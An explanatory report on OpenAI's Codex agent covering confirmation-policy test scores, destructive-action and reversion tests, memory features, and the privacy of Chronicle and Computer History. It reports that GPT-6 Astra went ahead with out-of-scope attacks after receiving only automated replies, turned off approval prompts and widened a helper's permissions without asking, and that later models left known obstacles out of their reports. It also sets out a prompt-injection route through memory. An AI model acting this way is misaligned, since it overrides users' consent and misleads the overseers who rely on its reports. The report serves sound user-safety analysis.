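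OpenAI reported that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have. This measure, called recall, doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the 90% figure. It is close to the 92% recall, which suggests OpenAI assumed users would catch nearly every mistake once the model asked. That assumption is plausible for the misdirected email if the question names the recipient, but less so for the medication reminder, where the user would have to notice a wrong date in an otherwise sensible request.

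Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused it on sensitive sites, such as email services, if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI describes no general equivalent for Codex. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had expanded on Operator's controls when it combined Operator's browser with research tools and a terminal in July 2025.

### From one trained policy to written rules

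Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained the model on a single policy for when to ask the user for confirmation. In March 2026, OpenAI instead began training the model to follow whatever confirmation policy it receives as text. That policy combines the platform's rules for high-risk actions with rules from the developer, the person or company building a product on the model through OpenAI's API. A developer whose agent fills in forms on a test website could ask for fewer confirmations, while an accounting firm could require one before any change to an invoice.

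If the two parts conflict, an "instruction hierarchy" determines which one the model should follow. OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's, and both outrank the user's instructions. A developer should not be able to override an OpenAI rule about payments, for example. Text the model reads in an email or web page should not override any of these instructions.

OpenAI can now correct a bad rule by editing text instead of retraining the model. But the model still has to apply the rule properly at every step, and unlike the sandbox, the policy can't block anything.

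OpenAI wrote in March that the new design could also let users customize the policy, for example by making it stricter in some areas, but that it was not launching this option yet. Neither its April card for GPT-5.5 nor its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats this in the section on confirmations. A user can write "ask me before you send anything" in a request, but the published scores don't show how reliably the model follows such instructions.

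It is also unclear how the policy applied to the Codex app in April. In the manual, OpenAI says only that Codex "may" ask before sensitive or disruptive actions. The March and April cards say that OpenAI supplies the policy in ChatGPT and the API, but they don't mention the Codex app. The app probably had a similar policy, because Codex users signed in with ChatGPT accounts and used the same models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described the policy as the "default for users", again without naming the app. By then OpenAI had merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, so the omission matters less.

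### How often the model asks

OpenAI tests when its models ask for confirmation during computer use, in three categories. It introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 and also ran it on earlier models. The table includes Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models OpenAI released in July.

| Confirmation test | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
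| Financial transaction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Higher scores are better. OpenAI does not define the categories, but judging by their names, the first covers steps such as purchases and transfers, and the second covers messages that could have serious consequences. "General confirmation" presumably covers other steps where the model should ask first, such as deleting something.

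The cards also leave out the number of tasks, the applications involved and the grading rules. Without the number of tasks, small changes in score are hard to interpret. If the financial test had 50 tasks, a single failure would account for the drop from 1.00 to 0.98. Because of rounding, a score of 1.00 could also include one failure in 200 tasks.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether a model is penalized for asking too often. If the score is a recall figure like Operator's, a model could improve it by asking about everything. In separate tests on conversations representative of ChatGPT use, OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among deceptive behaviors because it found this behavior in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Those tests cover ChatGPT conversations generally, so they don't show how often an agent would interrupt someone using a Mac.

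The general score has hardly changed across generations. GPT-5.2 Thinking also scored 0.94 on the new test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower despite being much more capable. But nearly equal confirmation scores evidently don't guarantee equal restraint. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although the rates remained low.

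### What 0.94 could mean in a long task

Suppose Codex is clearing out an old customer database, and 20 of its steps each need a confirmation. If the model handles each one correctly with probability 0.94, and each result is independent of the others, the probability that it handles all 20 correctly is 0.94 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.94^20 ≈ 0.29

So the model would ask for all 20 confirmations about 29% of the time, and would miss 1.2 on average. If the task needed only five, it would ask for all of them about 73% of the time. To reach 90% with 20, it would need a score of about 0.995 on each.

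Real use may be better or worse than this, mainly because the failures are unlikely to be independent. The model might always ask before deleting a record but never before merging two. Its average could still be 0.94, but it would fail on every merge, and a user who only deletes records would see no failures. When failures cluster like this, a task is more likely to have none, but they do more damage when they happen.

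The calculation also treats the score as the chance of success at one step, but OpenAI may have graded whole tasks instead. It may also have counted unnecessary questions as failures, in which case some of the 6% of failures would be harmless. The test tasks may be harder or easier than working in a customer database, and most tasks have far fewer than 20 risky steps.

A missed confirmation does harm only if the step was wrong. If Codex places the order the user wanted without asking, the user still gets the right goods. Operator, an early agent, made 13 errors in 100 tasks, but this is only a rough guide to Codex because Operator used a much older model and the tasks were everyday browser tasks.

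### Undoing the agent's work without undoing the user's

A confirmation can't help if the model fails to detect that its next action will destroy something. The danger is greater when Codex works in the background, because the user may be changing the same files.

Suppose Codex is reorganizing a folder of reports while the user adds a paragraph to one of them. The user dislikes the new arrangement and tells Codex to put everything back. Codex should reverse its own changes and keep the new paragraph. Restoring the old copy of the report would delete that paragraph, but the model may do this without asking because the user requested the reversal.

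OpenAI has three tests for this kind of failure. The first measures whether a model avoids accidentally destructive actions. OpenAI explained in July that it adversarially adds user changes and data to the task, then checks whether the model overwrites them. In the other two, the model has to undo its own work after a long session. "Perfect reversion" measures how completely it does so, and "user work preserved" measures whether it leaves the simulated user's changes intact.

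| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action avoidance | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Perfect reversion | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| User work preserved | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.5 was much better at reversing its own changes, but only slightly better at protecting the user's work. If the last score is a share of test cases, the model failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of them. OpenAI chose long, challenging sessions for the last two tests, so this is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The cards again don't give task counts, define a "perfect" reversion, or specify whether one requires the user's work to survive.

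These tests focus on workspaces with files to clean up or restore. They provide little information about undoing a series of clicks in a calendar or customer database, where Codex may have no earlier copy to restore.

The July results were no better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoidance, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in a rerun of the test. OpenAI also reported a stricter measure, which requires the model to finish the task correctly without overwriting the user's data. Both models scored 0.44, so more than half the time they failed to finish the task correctly, overwrote the user's data, or did both.

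OpenAI disclosed in the same card that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompts to make them cautious about overwriting, so their avoidance scores measured the model and prompts together. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without those prompts. Removing them might explain the lower score, but OpenAI did not publish the comparison that would show whether it does.

### Does the policy prevent harm?

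The confirmation scores measure whether the model asks. In September, OpenAI published a more useful test, which counts unwanted outcomes with and without the confirmation policy. The models worked in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

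| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. It reduced data exfiltration, where data ends up somewhere it shouldn't, by much less. This may be because a payment button is easy to recognize as risky, while data can leak through a step that looks routine, such as attaching the wrong file.

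Astra caused far fewer unwanted outcomes even without the policy, so the policy had less to prevent. With the policy, its overall rate of unwanted outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data exfiltration rose slightly. Changes this small could be due to chance, which can't be checked without task counts or margins of error. The remaining failures may also be cases where the model fails to detect that it should ask, which a rule about asking would not fix.

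OpenAI designed these tasks to cause problems, so the percentages don't predict how often ordinary users will encounter them. Astra's low rates have also drawn some skepticism. Transformer quoted Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier security incident involving OpenAI's models, as saying he was not encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehavior fall from a high rate to about zero.

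Astra did not always wait for an answer either. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it could attack targets outside the agreed scope. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. These tasks were much more extreme than returning a pair of shoes, but they show that a test that ends when the model asks for permission can miss what it does next.

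Astra could also turn off requests for approval. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks and found 34 in which Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one example, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and merge the results when they met certain conditions. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections, and turned off approval for individual actions.

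GPT-6 Astra is no longer the newest model, since OpenAI has brought GPT-6.2 to Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. He is less reassured than OpenAI because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

### Do people read the questions?

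A common objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them, a problem often called approval fatigue. Someone who has approved 30 harmless steps in a row may approve the next one out of habit, even if it sends money to the wrong account. Codex users are particularly exposed because they may also receive requests to use applications, visit websites and run commands while they are trying to do something else.

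OpenAI's confirmation scores give a model credit for asking even if a real user would have clicked "yes" without looking. The share of mistaken steps that confirmations catch is the share the model asks about multiplied by the share of those mistakes the user then notices.

The best confirmation score may not give the best protection, because extra questions might make the user less attentive. Suppose the model asks about 94% of mistaken steps and the user notices the problem in 80% of those cases. Together they stop about 75% of the mistakes. If OpenAI made the model ask about every step, it would ask about all the mistaken ones, but the user might tire of the questions and notice only 70% of the problems. Together they would then stop only 70% of the mistakes. The figures for the user are invented for illustration.

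Asking less is also risky. In OpenAI's September test, Sol made unauthorized transactions about five times as often without the policy. However, OpenAI doesn't explain how its tests simulated the user's answers. If the simulated user read every question carefully, a tired person would benefit less from the policy. But even a user who missed half the warnings would have had a chance to stop some of those payments.

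The objection is therefore a better reason to choose questions carefully than to drop them. Operator's original ranking by severity and reversibility is still a sensible guide. Codex could rename a draft without asking, since the user can change the name back in seconds, and ask only before payments, deletions and messages to other people.

The wording of the question also matters. Tenten advises developers building on GPT-6 Astra to make approval requests for irreversible actions show the target, scope and expected change. One of Operator's published examples comes fairly close. Operator identified the Gmail label whose messages it had selected, said it was about to delete them all, and asked whether to proceed. The user could check the label, but the question didn't include the number of messages.

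The user also has to rely on the model to describe the step accurately. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a model omits the same kind of detail from a confirmation request, even a user who reads every word may approve the wrong thing.

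## What does Codex's memory keep, and who controls it?

When the Memories feature is on, Codex makes notes from earlier threads and adds them to later ones. Users don't have to explain the same project repeatedly, but a detail from one task, such as a client's name or a line from a web page, can affect another task weeks later.

Codex's Memories feature is off by default, but the user can turn it on in the app's settings or in config.toml. According to OpenAI's manual page *Memories* (copy from 26 May 2026), the notes Codex keeps can cover the user's preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls. If a rule must always apply, OpenAI tells users to put it in the project's documentation or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that people write for Codex, instead of relying on Memories.

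### From an idle thread to a note

Codex skips very short sessions. It waits until a thread has been idle for some time, so that it doesn't summarize unfinished work. A model then reads the thread and extracts points that seem useful for later. Codex redacts secrets, such as passwords, from the extracted text, and a model merges the new points with the existing memories.

Codex stores its memories as text files in ~/.codex/memories, in the user's home directory. *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a short summary, a longer searchable file called MEMORY.md, and recaps of individual threads. In later threads, Codex adds the summary to the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions. The model can search the longer files for details, according to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, a Chinese guide to the source code. Other features can add to these memories, as Chronicle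 did with material from the user's screen.

The limits below come from OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, in a copy from four days after the April launch.

| Limit | Default | What the user can set |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time before Codex considers a thread | 6 hours | 1 to 48 hours |
| Maximum age of a thread | 30 days | 0 to 90 days |
| Threads considered in one background pass | 16 | Up to 128 |
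| Recent extracts kept for merging | 256 | Up to 4,096 |
| Time without use before Codex leaves a memory out of merging | 30 days | 0 to 365 days |

Suppose a programmer stops work at 5 p.m. on Monday. The thread becomes eligible for processing at 11 p.m., but Codex processes old threads only after the user starts a new one, so the notes would appear on Tuesday morning at the earliest, perhaps too late for that day's first thread. Codex can also skip processing when the user is close to a usage limit.

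The last limit in the table starts from a memory's last use rather than its creation, so a note that Codex uses every week could last indefinitely.

### What the user can turn off

Codex has separate settings for creating and using memories, and both are on once the user enables the memory feature. A user about to start a confidential job can stop Codex from creating memories while it continues to use the old ones. Someone who suspects an outdated memory is causing mistakes can instead stop Codex from using memories and let it keep creating new ones.

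The setting for creating memories applies to new threads. If the user turns it off after discussing something sensitive, that thread may still be eligible for memory creation. The user can type `/memories` in the thread to choose whether Codex may use it for future memories and whether Codex can draw on existing memories there. Neither choice changes the general settings.

Users can read the memory files, but OpenAI calls them "generated state" and advises against relying on hand edits to control what Codex remembers. Codex also keeps memory records in a local database, so a later merge might restore a line that the user deleted from a file.

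*Memory Lifecycle Management* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a command that removes a single memory, `/m_drop`, and another that clears them all. The command-line version of the app also has a "Reset all memories" option. According to *Codex memories 三个选项的长期记忆实现*, this option clears the memory folders and related database records but keeps the original threads and leaves the memory feature on, so Codex could presumably extract the same points again from any thread that is still recent enough.

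### Why threads that used the web are a special case

Another setting keeps threads out of memory if they used web search or outside tools connected through MCP. It was off by default in April. By late May, OpenAI had renamed it `disable_on_external_context` and broadened its description to cover "external context", with those tools as examples.

OpenAI doesn't explain in the manual why a user might want this, but prompt injection is an obvious reason. Suppose Codex searches for help with an error and reads a page where an attacker has mixed real advice with a claim that projects of this kind should always download a certain component from the attacker's address. The current task doesn't need the component, so Codex doesn't act on the claim. But the model that extracts memories might record the address as a project convention. When the user asks Codex to add the component a week later, Codex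 receives the address from memory, alongside the user's own preferences. The user sees no suspicious page, because Codex read it in a different thread.

A model may also give the address more weight in memory than it would on the page. Web text is at the bottom of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, but if a sentence from a page gets into the memory summary, Codex puts it in the system prompt, where a model could more easily mistake it for a legitimate instruction.

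Excluding these threads would prevent this particular attack, but Codex would then learn nothing from many ordinary threads, because programmers look things up constantly. The setting may also miss some untrusted text, since OpenAI's examples don't include files in a project the user has downloaded, or pages that Codex reads by operating Chrome through computer use. If a thread involved either, the user can use `/memories` to choose whether to exclude it.

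### A convention, a client and a key

Suppose a freelance programmer is building a booking website with Codex. In one thread, she tells Codex to write all dates with the year first, mentions that the client is Northgate Dental, and pastes in an access key, which works like a password for an online service.

The date format is the kind of detail Memories is meant to keep, since OpenAI lists project conventions among its examples. But OpenAI doesn't guarantee that Codex will record any particular convention, or apply it every time. If a wrong date format would break the website, the programmer should put the rule in AGENTS.md.

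OpenAI makes no specific promise about the client's name. It says Codex redacts "secrets" but doesn't define the word, and a company's name would not normally count as a secret. The extraction model may omit the name as irrelevant or include it in a recap of the thread.

If Codex does keep the name, it may also appear in work for someone else. In a February 2026 note in Codex's source history, reproduced in *Commit graph*, the developer jif-oai planned a single memory folder shared by all projects. Vaughan reports that users commonly complained of memories from one project appearing in another. A freelancer may have a contractual duty not to mention one client to another, so she would do better to exclude the thread from memory before it has been idle for six hours.

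The access key has the clearest protection, because Codex should redact it from the generated memory. Even so, OpenAI tells users not to store secrets in memories and to review the files before sharing them. It doesn't explain how Codex recognizes a secret. In its *ChatGPT Business* release notes, OpenAI says that a different feature, which lets users share a copy of a Codex chat, redacts "known secret patterns" but may leave other sensitive content. If Memories uses a similar method, it would probably catch a key with a standard prefix more reliably than a password that looks like an ordinary word.

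Redaction also applies only to the generated memory. The key is still in the original thread, and the extraction model has probably read it there. If the programmer pasted it by mistake, her best option is to cancel the key with the service that issued it.

### Local files, remote models

The memory files are on the user's machine, but the models that write and read them normally run on OpenAI's servers. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* that no memory content goes to those servers "beyond the model calls required for extraction and consolidation". That exception is large, because Codex sends material from the thread when a model extracts memories and sends the notes when a model merges them. It then sends the summary with each later thread that uses it.

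Local storage still lets the user read every file to check what Codex has kept, and delete the folder. However, it doesn't keep the contents from OpenAI, and the word "local" in the manual could easily suggest that it does.

Codex can also use an open model on the user's computer, through a program such as Ollama, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Memory processing could then be local too if Codex uses the same model to create memories, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it does.

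Less is public about memory for Codex tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud. Mem0's *How memory works in Codex CLI* notes that OpenAI has said memory persists across cloud sessions but hasn't documented its storage or retention in similar detail. Mem0 sells its own memory product, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps.

### Training and retention

The ChatGPT data controls that apply to Codex's screenshots also cover everything else Codex processes. The main control, "Improve the model for everyone", determines whether OpenAI may train its models on the user's content. The defaults below come from a November 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

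| Account | Does OpenAI train on content by default? | How to change this |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus or Pro | Yes | The user can turn off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare | No | The organization can opt in |
| API | No | The customer can opt in |

A Plus subscriber who has never changed this setting might ask Codex to find a delivery date in Mail. OpenAI may then use the thread for training, including any screenshots that show messages from other people, who can't control the subscriber's settings.

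Turning the setting off affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user rates a response with a thumbs up or down. It may also use personal-account sessions in Daybreak, a program for sensitive security work, to improve its models even when the setting is off.

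Codex has a second training setting, "Include environments", which covers additional context from the environments where Codex works. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change this setting, so a user who wants to opt out completely has to check it too. OpenAI's help pages don't give its default or specify what "additional context" includes.

Opting out of training doesn't delete anything. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* explains that OpenAI keeps signed-in users' Codex chats in their accounts until the users delete them. Users have to archive a chat before they can delete it from the archive. OpenAI then removes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for security, safety or legal reasons. If the user allowed training, OpenAI may also keep a copy that it has already separated from the user's identity.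 Organizations can set retention rules for business and other managed accounts.

Those deletion instructions don't mention memory files or screenshots. Deleting a chat presumably deletes any screenshots in it, but it may not remove the notes in ~/.codex/memories, which are separate files. To erase Northgate Dental from Codex, the freelancer should therefore delete both the thread and any memory of it. If she clears only the memories, Codex may find the name in the thread again.

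### Codex's memory and ChatGPT's

ChatGPT has its own memory. In June 2026, OpenAI released a more capable version that works in the background, combining information from many past conversations and updating it over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a planned trip to Singapore, which the memory later records as a trip the user has taken.

This sounds like what Codex does with old threads, but OpenAI treats the two as separate. When the new version reached business accounts on 25 June, OpenAI said that it did not affect Codex memory. The products have since moved into one desktop app, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* (1 December copy) states that Codex's history "remains separate from ChatGPT history". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists sources including past chats, saved files and connected apps, but not Codex threads, though the list may not be complete.

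Users should therefore not expect ChatGPT's memory switch to control Codex's. The review tools also differ. ChatGPT can show sources below a personalized answer, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but its memory summary may leave things out. OpenAI describes no such source list for Codex, although users can read the files Codex's memories come from.

The separation is not complete. In August, OpenAI added Computer History, an optional Mac feature that records the user's actions in selected apps and requires Memories. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes how the feature turns those actions into memory files that both ChatGPT and Codex can use.

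## What did Chronicle record from the screen, and why did critics object?

The ordinary Memories feature learns from the user's threads with Codex. Chronicle, a preview OpenAI released four days after the April update, also learned from screenshots of the user's screen. In August, OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which records clicks and typing instead.

According to Neowin, Codex could use Chronicle to work out which on-screen error a programmer meant when they asked why a build was failing, so they didn't have to paste in the message. If the full answer was in a file or a Slack thread, Codex could use Chronicle to identify that source and then read it directly.

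To start Chronicle, the user turned on Memories and then Chronicle in Codex's settings, and granted the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now watches your screen to remember what you're working on* explains. Codex asks for permission for each application before computer use, but press accounts mention no such request for Chronicle. It captured the display regardless of which applications were on it.

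### From a screen capture to a memory

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* gives the fullest account of how Chronicle worked. Background agents captured the screen and stored the images temporarily on the Mac. Chronicle sent selected frames to OpenAI's servers, where a short-lived Codex session extracted their text. The session could also use the timing of the captures and the location of the file in the active window. It then wrote summaries, which Chronicle saved on the Mac as Markdown, a plain-text format. Codex used these summaries like its other memories.

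OpenAI's shortest description of this process omitted the middle step. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI’s new feature is just like Windows Recall*, the company said that Chronicle stored captures temporarily on the device to generate memories, "also stored on device". Both statements are true, but a reader could easily conclude that the images never left the Mac.

The images, OpenAI's copies of them and the finished memories lasted for different lengths of time.

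| Material | Location | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Screen captures | A temporary folder on the Mac | Chronicle deleted them after six hours, while it was running |
| Frames sent for processing | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI said it didn't keep them after processing, unless the law required it |
| Memories | Markdown files on the Mac | Until the user deleted them |

Some reports confused Chronicle's retention periods. SC Media's *OpenAI’s Chronicle mirrors Microsoft Recall’s privacy concerns* incorrectly says the memories last up to six hours, but its next sentence correctly says their text remains until deleted.

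If a user compared mortgage offers at 10 a.m., Chronicle would delete its pictures of the offers by about 4 p.m., and OpenAI would normally discard its copies much sooner. But a note naming the bank and the amount could still be on the Mac a year later.

Help Net Security and Neowin both report that deletion under the six-hour rule happened while Chronicle was active. It is unclear what happened to the latest captures if the user turned Chronicle off, as someone might do after noticing that it had captured something private.

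OpenAI said it did not train its models on the captures. The memories had weaker protection. Once Codex used a memory in a thread, only the user's ordinary data controls applied to it, so a description of the screen could end up in training data.

### OpenAI's safeguards and warnings

Chronicle was off by default and had no access to the microphone or the Mac's audio. Users could pause it from the menu bar, and OpenAI recommended pausing it before meetings or when viewing sensitive material. The company also told users not to record meetings or communications with other people without consent.

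Pausing Chronicle protects only the sensitive content that a user expects to see. Someone can pause it before opening a payslip, but not before a friend's unexpected message about a medical test appears on screen. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* objected that the advice to pause left users to manage a risk OpenAI had created. That seems fair, since users had to remember to pause many times a day.

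OpenAI warned that Chronicle used up subscribers' rate limits quickly and stored memories unencrypted in a folder that might contain sensitive information. It also warned of a greater risk of prompt injection. With Chronicle on, a user could expose Codex to hidden instructions just by looking at a web page. According to the newsletter The AI Economy, OpenAI recommended pausing the feature before visiting untrusted sites, though people often can't tell in advance which sites those are.

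### The comparison with Microsoft's Recall

Almost every report compared Chronicle with Recall, a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen so users can search for what they have seen. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024. Signal president Meredith Whittaker called it "a dangerous honeypot for hackers", and Microsoft put it on hold in June. By then, the researcher Alexander Hagenah had shown that attackers could extract information from its unencrypted database, as iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* recounts.

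Microsoft then redesigned Recall and relaunched it in April 2025. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new design, and Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains the settings. The table compares the redesigned Recall with Chronicle.

| | Recall after the redesign | Chronicle |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Pictures of the screen every few seconds | Pictures of the screen at intervals |
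| Processing | On the PC | Selected frames on OpenAI's servers |
| What stays on the computer | Pictures and a search index, within time and storage limits the user can set | Pictures for six hours, then only text |
| Encryption | Windows encrypts the pictures and the index | Chronicle did not encrypt the memories |
| Sign-in | The user confirms their identity with Windows Hello each time they open Recall | Press accounts mention no separate sign-in |
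| Filters | Chosen apps and websites, private browsing, and probable passwords and card numbers | Press accounts mention only the pause control |

Recall had better protection on most of these points, but it also had more to protect. A thief who got into Recall's store could find a picture of the user's passport, while one who copied Chronicle's folder after six hours would find at most a written description.

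Microsoft encrypted Recall's contents, but in 2026 Hagenah showed that a program running under the user's own account could still extract them. Microsoft replied that this was within the documented design and not a vulnerability. Encrypting Chronicle's memories would therefore have reduced the risk from other programs without removing it. A sign-in like Recall's would still have stopped a colleague at an unlocked computer from reading the memories.

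OpenAI could also have avoided sending pictures to its servers. The Next Web points to Screenpipe, an open-source tool that captures the screen continuously and processes everything on the user's machine. The finished notes would still have gone to OpenAI's servers, like Codex's other memories, but a picture of a whole screen usually contains much more than the few sentences a model keeps.

### The critics' case

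The plain-text files drew the most criticism. The Next Web wrote that any process on the computer could read them, and OpenAI acknowledged that other applications might have access. A malicious program running under the user's account can often already read their documents, but Chronicle made theft more rewarding by gathering traces of many applications in one folder. If a user had an encrypted chat open, Chronicle could save the gist of it in a file with no encryption of its own.

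Users also had no practical way to check OpenAI's promise not to keep the frames sent to it, and the promise had an exception for legal requirements. The AI Economy wrote that OpenAI had not fully answered questions about who has custody of such data and whether a court could demand it. If OpenAI deletes the frames quickly, it has little to hand over, but a court could order a company to keep material it would otherwise delete.

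Chronicle also captured other people's information. Someone who sent the user a private message had not turned Chronicle on, couldn't pause it, and probably didn't know about it.

In Chronicle's defense, users chose to turn it on and could read, edit or delete its memories. The AI Economy said it cut the "context tax" of developers explaining the same project at the start of every session, and considered that purpose narrower than Recall's aim of making everything on the PC searchable. Greg Brockman, who as OpenAI's president is not a neutral judge, said Chronicle felt "surprisingly magical to use".

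These are good answers for the user, since an adult who has read the warnings is entitled to decide that the convenience is worth the risk. But the user can't consent for the friend who sent the message, who also can't inspect the files.

Windows Central considered Chronicle less controversial than Recall, at least in theory, because its scope was limited to developers' workflows. Chronicle was intended for that work, but it could also capture family messages and bank balances on a programmer's screen, and the only reported way to exclude them was to pause it.

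Chronicle still drew much less criticism than Recall had. The AI Economy suggested that this was because Microsoft had promoted Recall as a main selling point of a new class of PCs, while OpenAI offered Chronicle as a preview inside a coding agent. Chronicle also required the Pro plan, at $100 a month or more, so few people could have turned it on by accident.

### Computer History replaces the screenshots

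On 13 August 2026, OpenAI released Computer History in the ChatGPT desktop app for Mac. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, OpenAI called it a rebuilt system, not just a new name for Chronicle. It became available to Business and Enterprise customers as well as Pro subscribers, so many more offices could use it.

Computer History records what OpenAI calls interaction events. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) lists these as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, switches between applications, and context that macOS provides through its accessibility system. The feature takes no screenshots and records no sound, so it doesn't need the Screen Recording permission.

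This can still produce a lot of data. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use generated about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds. OpenAI's servers process the events in a short-lived Codex session, as they did with Chronicle's frames, and the resulting memories go into a timeline on the Mac.

MacStories found that the app wrote a new entry every ten minutes, and one entry was almost 700 words long. At that rate, an eight-hour day would produce 48 entries, or more than 33,000 words if they were all that long.

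The change of method altered what the feature could capture. In the table below, the Chronicle column follows from its use of screenshots, and the Computer History column relies largely on Kaspersky's account.

| What the user does | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a scanned passport | Could capture the page | Can record the file's name, but not the image |
| Joins a video call | Could capture faces and slides | Records the window title, and the words if live captions are on |
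| Types an angry reply, then deletes it | Would miss it unless a capture fell in between | Could record the typing |
| Types a password that appears as dots | Would capture the dots | Does not read the field |
| Browses in a private window | Press accounts mention no exclusion | Excludes it |
| Reads a friend's message | Could capture it | Could record the text, unless the user has excluded the app |

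### Which objections did this answer?

OpenAI no longer receives pictures of the desktop. That removes the most alarming part of Chronicle, especially for people who work with scans, photographs or video. But events describing the user's activity on the Mac still go to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI again says that it doesn't train on the event files, or keep them after processing unless the law requires it.

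Users also have much better controls. They can exclude specific apps and websites, or allow only the ones they list. They can delete a single entry, or everything from the last ten minutes, hour or day. Someone who forgot to pause the feature before reading a private message can remove that part of the record later, although doing so doesn't retract anything Codex has already used in a thread.

The memories are still unencrypted. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* identified this as the one thing that had not changed. OpenAI warns that other programs running under the same macOS account may be able to read the memories. The raw events are better protected because the app keeps them in a container that other programs need permission to open. But the events can stay on the Mac for up to 48 hours, eight times as long as Chronicle's captures.

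The promise about training is also narrower than it seems. Tarre reports that when ChatGPT uses a memory in a later chat, it may also include the relevant interaction events. After that, only the user's ordinary data controls keep those events out of training.

Recording what people type brought a new objection. The Register called Computer History "a keylogging and event capture system", in a report that Slashdot's *OpenAI Ditches Recall-Style Screenshot Surveillance For Friendly Keylogging* quotes at length. The word "keylogger" accurately describes the data, but it usually suggests spyware installed in secret, which is unfair to a feature that users turn on themselves after reading a warning. A sentence that someone types and then deletes is now easier to capture than it was with occasional screenshots.

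Kaspersky makes the strongest case against the new version. It warns that infostealers, malware that searches a computer for valuable data, could steal a ready-made AI summary of the user's life. Even without passwords or card numbers, the details might help a criminal fake a convincing urgent email from the victim's boss. Kaspersky sells security software for the Mac, so it has a financial interest in this threat, but its main advice costs nothing to follow. It advises doctors, lawyers and others with duties of confidentiality to limit the feature or turn it off, and everyone else to exclude their private messaging and finance apps.

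Protecting other people's information is still the hardest problem. Kaspersky notes that if a contact sends self-deleting messages and the messaging window isn't marked as private, Computer History may keep a copy. The entry that MacStories published named a colleague the reviewer had briefly exchanged messages with, and when the reviewer asked Codex about that conversation, it answered correctly.

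OpenAI advises users to turn Computer History off while they communicate with other people, unless those people have given express consent. The MacStories reviewer, who was excited about the feature, doubted that many users would comply. The advice also conflicts with one of OpenAI's suggested uses, finding Slack conversations, because a user who followed it strictly would have no record of most of them.

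The objections to Computer History were about harm it might cause. In August, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor that does not represent the OECD's official view, classed the feature as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. The feature had only just been released, so the lack of reports was weak evidence that it was safe.

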